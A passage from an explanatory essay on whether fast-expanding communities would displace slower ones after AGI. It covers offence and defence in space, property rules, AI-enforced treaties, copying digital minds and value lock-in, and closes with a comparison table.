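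Attackers may already have the advantage close to Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking now favour attack, though he thinks the US Space Force could offset this by prioritising defensive technology. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also predicts that attack will be easier for roughly the first 20 years after settlers reach a new star, before they have a swarm to defend themselves. The danger would therefore be greatest early, while communities were still close together and had little protection.

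Some writers doubt that defenders would have the advantage even later. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that destruction gets easier as technology improves. Countries took centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could now destroy any of them within an hour. At the limits of technology, someone might release self-replicating machines that hunt down other civilisations, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. One reader replied that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless present physics is badly wrong.

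Displacement usually involves taking territory, but vacuum decay would destroy a star system and leave the attacker nothing to settle. It is therefore a much greater threat to everyone's survival than to the slower community's share of territory. An expansionist might still threaten to trigger it, and a weaker community could make the same threat to keep expansionists away.

Deterrence of that sort may not be reliable. *Colder War* argues that mutual deterrence would fail in space and that someone would almost certainly strike first. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that an attacker would have reason to hesitate, because no attack is sure to succeed completely. Habitats at the edge of a star system and ships that left before the attack could survive and retaliate.

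One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will be dominant in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that unrestricted competition with locust-like values would therefore lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has tested these claims about weapons. The argument from distance is fairly strong for prepared civilisations in separate galaxies, but weak for neighbours on the same planet.

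### Rules that protect slower communities

Settler governments changed the rules when they wanted more land, whereas the Amish have to buy it. Where property is protected, a group can outgrow its neighbors without gaining any of their resources. Suppose two communities each start with a million people and half of all resources. One grows by 2 percent a year for 350 years, and the other doesn't grow at all. The first reaches about 1.02 billion people, or 99.9 percent of the population. If the law protects property and nobody sells any, it still has half of the resources, so it has about a thousandth as much per person as before, while members of the other community are as rich as they were at the start.

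The slower-growing community has almost disappeared as a share of the population but has lost none of its resources. This may satisfy someone who wants to preserve that community's way of life, but it may not satisfy someone who cares what most future people or minds will be like, since nearly all of them belong to the other community.

The law that protects property could change. If everyone in both communities had a vote, the growing community would have about 999 votes in every thousand. It could vote to divide all resources equally per person, which would leave the other community with 0.1 percent of them.

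Property law also doesn't determine who gets new resources. Suppose that after 350 years the two communities discover new resources equal to everything they already have. If they split these equally, each community still has half of the total. If they divide them by population, the growing community gets nearly all of them and ends up with 75 percent of the total. Forethought considers two other rules for star systems. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get most of the stars, while an auction would favour the richest groups. Strong property rights could then preserve that first division indefinitely, even if it was unfair.

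AGI might make rules much harder to break. Forethought describes how a government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put it in control of the police and army. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroyed one. It could restart the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

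Such a treaty would address the problem that the Cherokee faced, since a later government could not ignore it. But each side would need to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, and Forethought relies on future research to make this possible. Distance would also make enforcement harder. A government on Earth would wait years for news from even the nearest stars, so it might have to send AI enforcers with the settlers.

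The stronger side would also have to agree to the treaty. Forethought thinks that rapid progress in AI will probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. That country or alliance could protect slow-growing communities everywhere or take what they have. The technology would make its choice last longer but would not ensure that it chose to protect them.

### Faster growth through copying

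Human populations can hardly grow faster than about 4 percent a year without immigration, and children take many years to grow up. Digital minds would have neither limit. Anyone with the hardware could copy a trained mind, and the copy would start with all of the original's skills and values.

This could shorten displacement from centuries to years. In the earlier example of compound growth, a group that started as one person in a thousand took about 770 years to become a majority. If the group could double every year while the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would need ten years.

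But slower-growing communities could make copies too. If every community can multiply very quickly, all of them soon reach the limits set by energy and hardware. Where they share resources, the community willing to live on the least then has the advantage, as in the Lotka-Volterra equations. For digital minds, this might mean running on as little energy and hardware as possible. If each community has secure resources of its own, the minds that need the least can multiply only until they use up their own community's share.

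A community's strength might also depend less on its population if, as Carlsmith imagines, AI systems worked on people's behalf. Māori could not match Britain's population, but after AGI a community of a thousand people who wanted no more children could have a billion AI workers to protect it, as long as the workers were loyal and the community had enough energy to run them.

Copying therefore helps expansionists most if others refuse to copy or start late. Some communities might refuse on principle, for example because they think it wrong to create minds just to work. They would then be at a disadvantage regardless of family size.

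### Whether preserving values would end selection

High-growth communities have had trouble passing on their habits. Hutterite birth rates fell, and even among the Amish, some children leave the community. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to run institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years.

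Forethought describes other ways values could last. The same digital minds could stay in power indefinitely. People could choose the values of the AI systems they created and probably, in time, those of their biological children. They might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. A dictator who could design citizens never to want to rebel would not need to watch them.

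Preserving values would not by itself stop the most expansionist communities from winning. Long-range projections of Amish population growth are doubtful because customs change, but this source of doubt would not apply to a community that could guarantee its members would keep wanting to expand. Differences between communities would become permanent, and the fastest-growing one would keep gaining until it ran out of resources or someone stopped it.

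Competition stops selecting among values only when values no longer affect who succeeds. Some writers on AI call this the decoupling of values from competition, and expect it once minds are capable and patient enough. They extend the strategy-stealing assumption by arguing that a patient mind loses nothing by waiting if it copies the expansionists and can also ensure that its successors will share its values. Such a mind would expand as fast as the expansionists, so the mix of values would stay as it was when the technology arrived.

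Critics of this argument reply that a mind may be at a disadvantage if it insists that its successors share its values. It has to test every new design, and may have to reject a better one that it can't fully understand. It may also hesitate to send copies to distant places where it can't supervise them. A mind that cares less about its successors' values can skip the tests and spread faster.

A small difference in growth rate could have a large effect. Suppose a careless community doubles every year, while a careful one of the same initial size spends extra time on checks and doubles every 1.1 years. Each year, a tenth of the careless members who still hold their founders' values lose them, while the careful members all keep theirs. After 22 years, if neither community runs short of resources, the careless one is four times as large. Of everyone in the two communities, 20 percent hold the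 careful founders' values, 8 percent hold the careless founders' values, and 72 percent hold values that neither group of founders chose.

In this example, carelessness helps a community grow but doesn't help its original values spread. The careful founders' values do better than those of their careless rivals, but most of the future is guided by other values. This result fits Assadi's idea of an evolutionary future well, although neither community had to value expansion for its own sake.

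Competition also favours care in making successors, because minds that produce faithful successors leave more minds like themselves. The result might be a moderate amount of care, under which values could still change slowly. The best amount probably depends on the surroundings. Where there are new resources to claim, moving fast brings large gains, and unfamiliar conditions make successors harder to test. Once everything is claimed, the average population can't grow, and a careful mind loses less by taking its time.

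Nobody knows how much time and effort these checks would take. If AGI greatly reduces both, the difference in speed could almost vanish. The internal workings of today's AI systems are hard to understand, which is a reason to doubt that this will happen, but later systems may be built differently or may be much better at inspecting each other.

Secure possession of resources could end selection between communities, even if checking successors still took a lot of time and effort. If nobody can take a community's resources, it can test its successors for as long as it likes and still keep its share. Members or copies within the community might still compete with each other, so its values could change even if its borders stayed the same.

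### The conditions compared

The judgements about AGI in this table are tentative, and several depend on how early a community gains secure resources or reliable protection.

| Condition | Where it was present | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Communities need the same resources | European farmers, Bantu speakers and settlers; less so in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands | Likely on Earth; unlikely at first among unclaimed stars |
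| Disease weakens the defenders | Settlers in North America and New Zealand; unclear in prehistoric Europe | Unlikely, unless someone spreads it deliberately |
| Attackers can take what others hold | Settlers, the Nuer and New Guinea clans; unclear for Europe's first farmers | Likely early on; unknown between established star systems; unlikely between prepared galaxies |
| Rules fail to protect slower communities | Settler colonies and the Nuer expansion; not the Amish | Unknown |
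| One community multiplies much faster | Settlers, through births and immigration; unclear for early farmers | Likely if some communities copy digital minds and others refuse; otherwise unknown |
| Communities pass on their drive to expand | The Amish and Haredim so far; much less so the Hutterites; unknown in prehistory | Likely if AI can preserve values cheaply; otherwise unknown |
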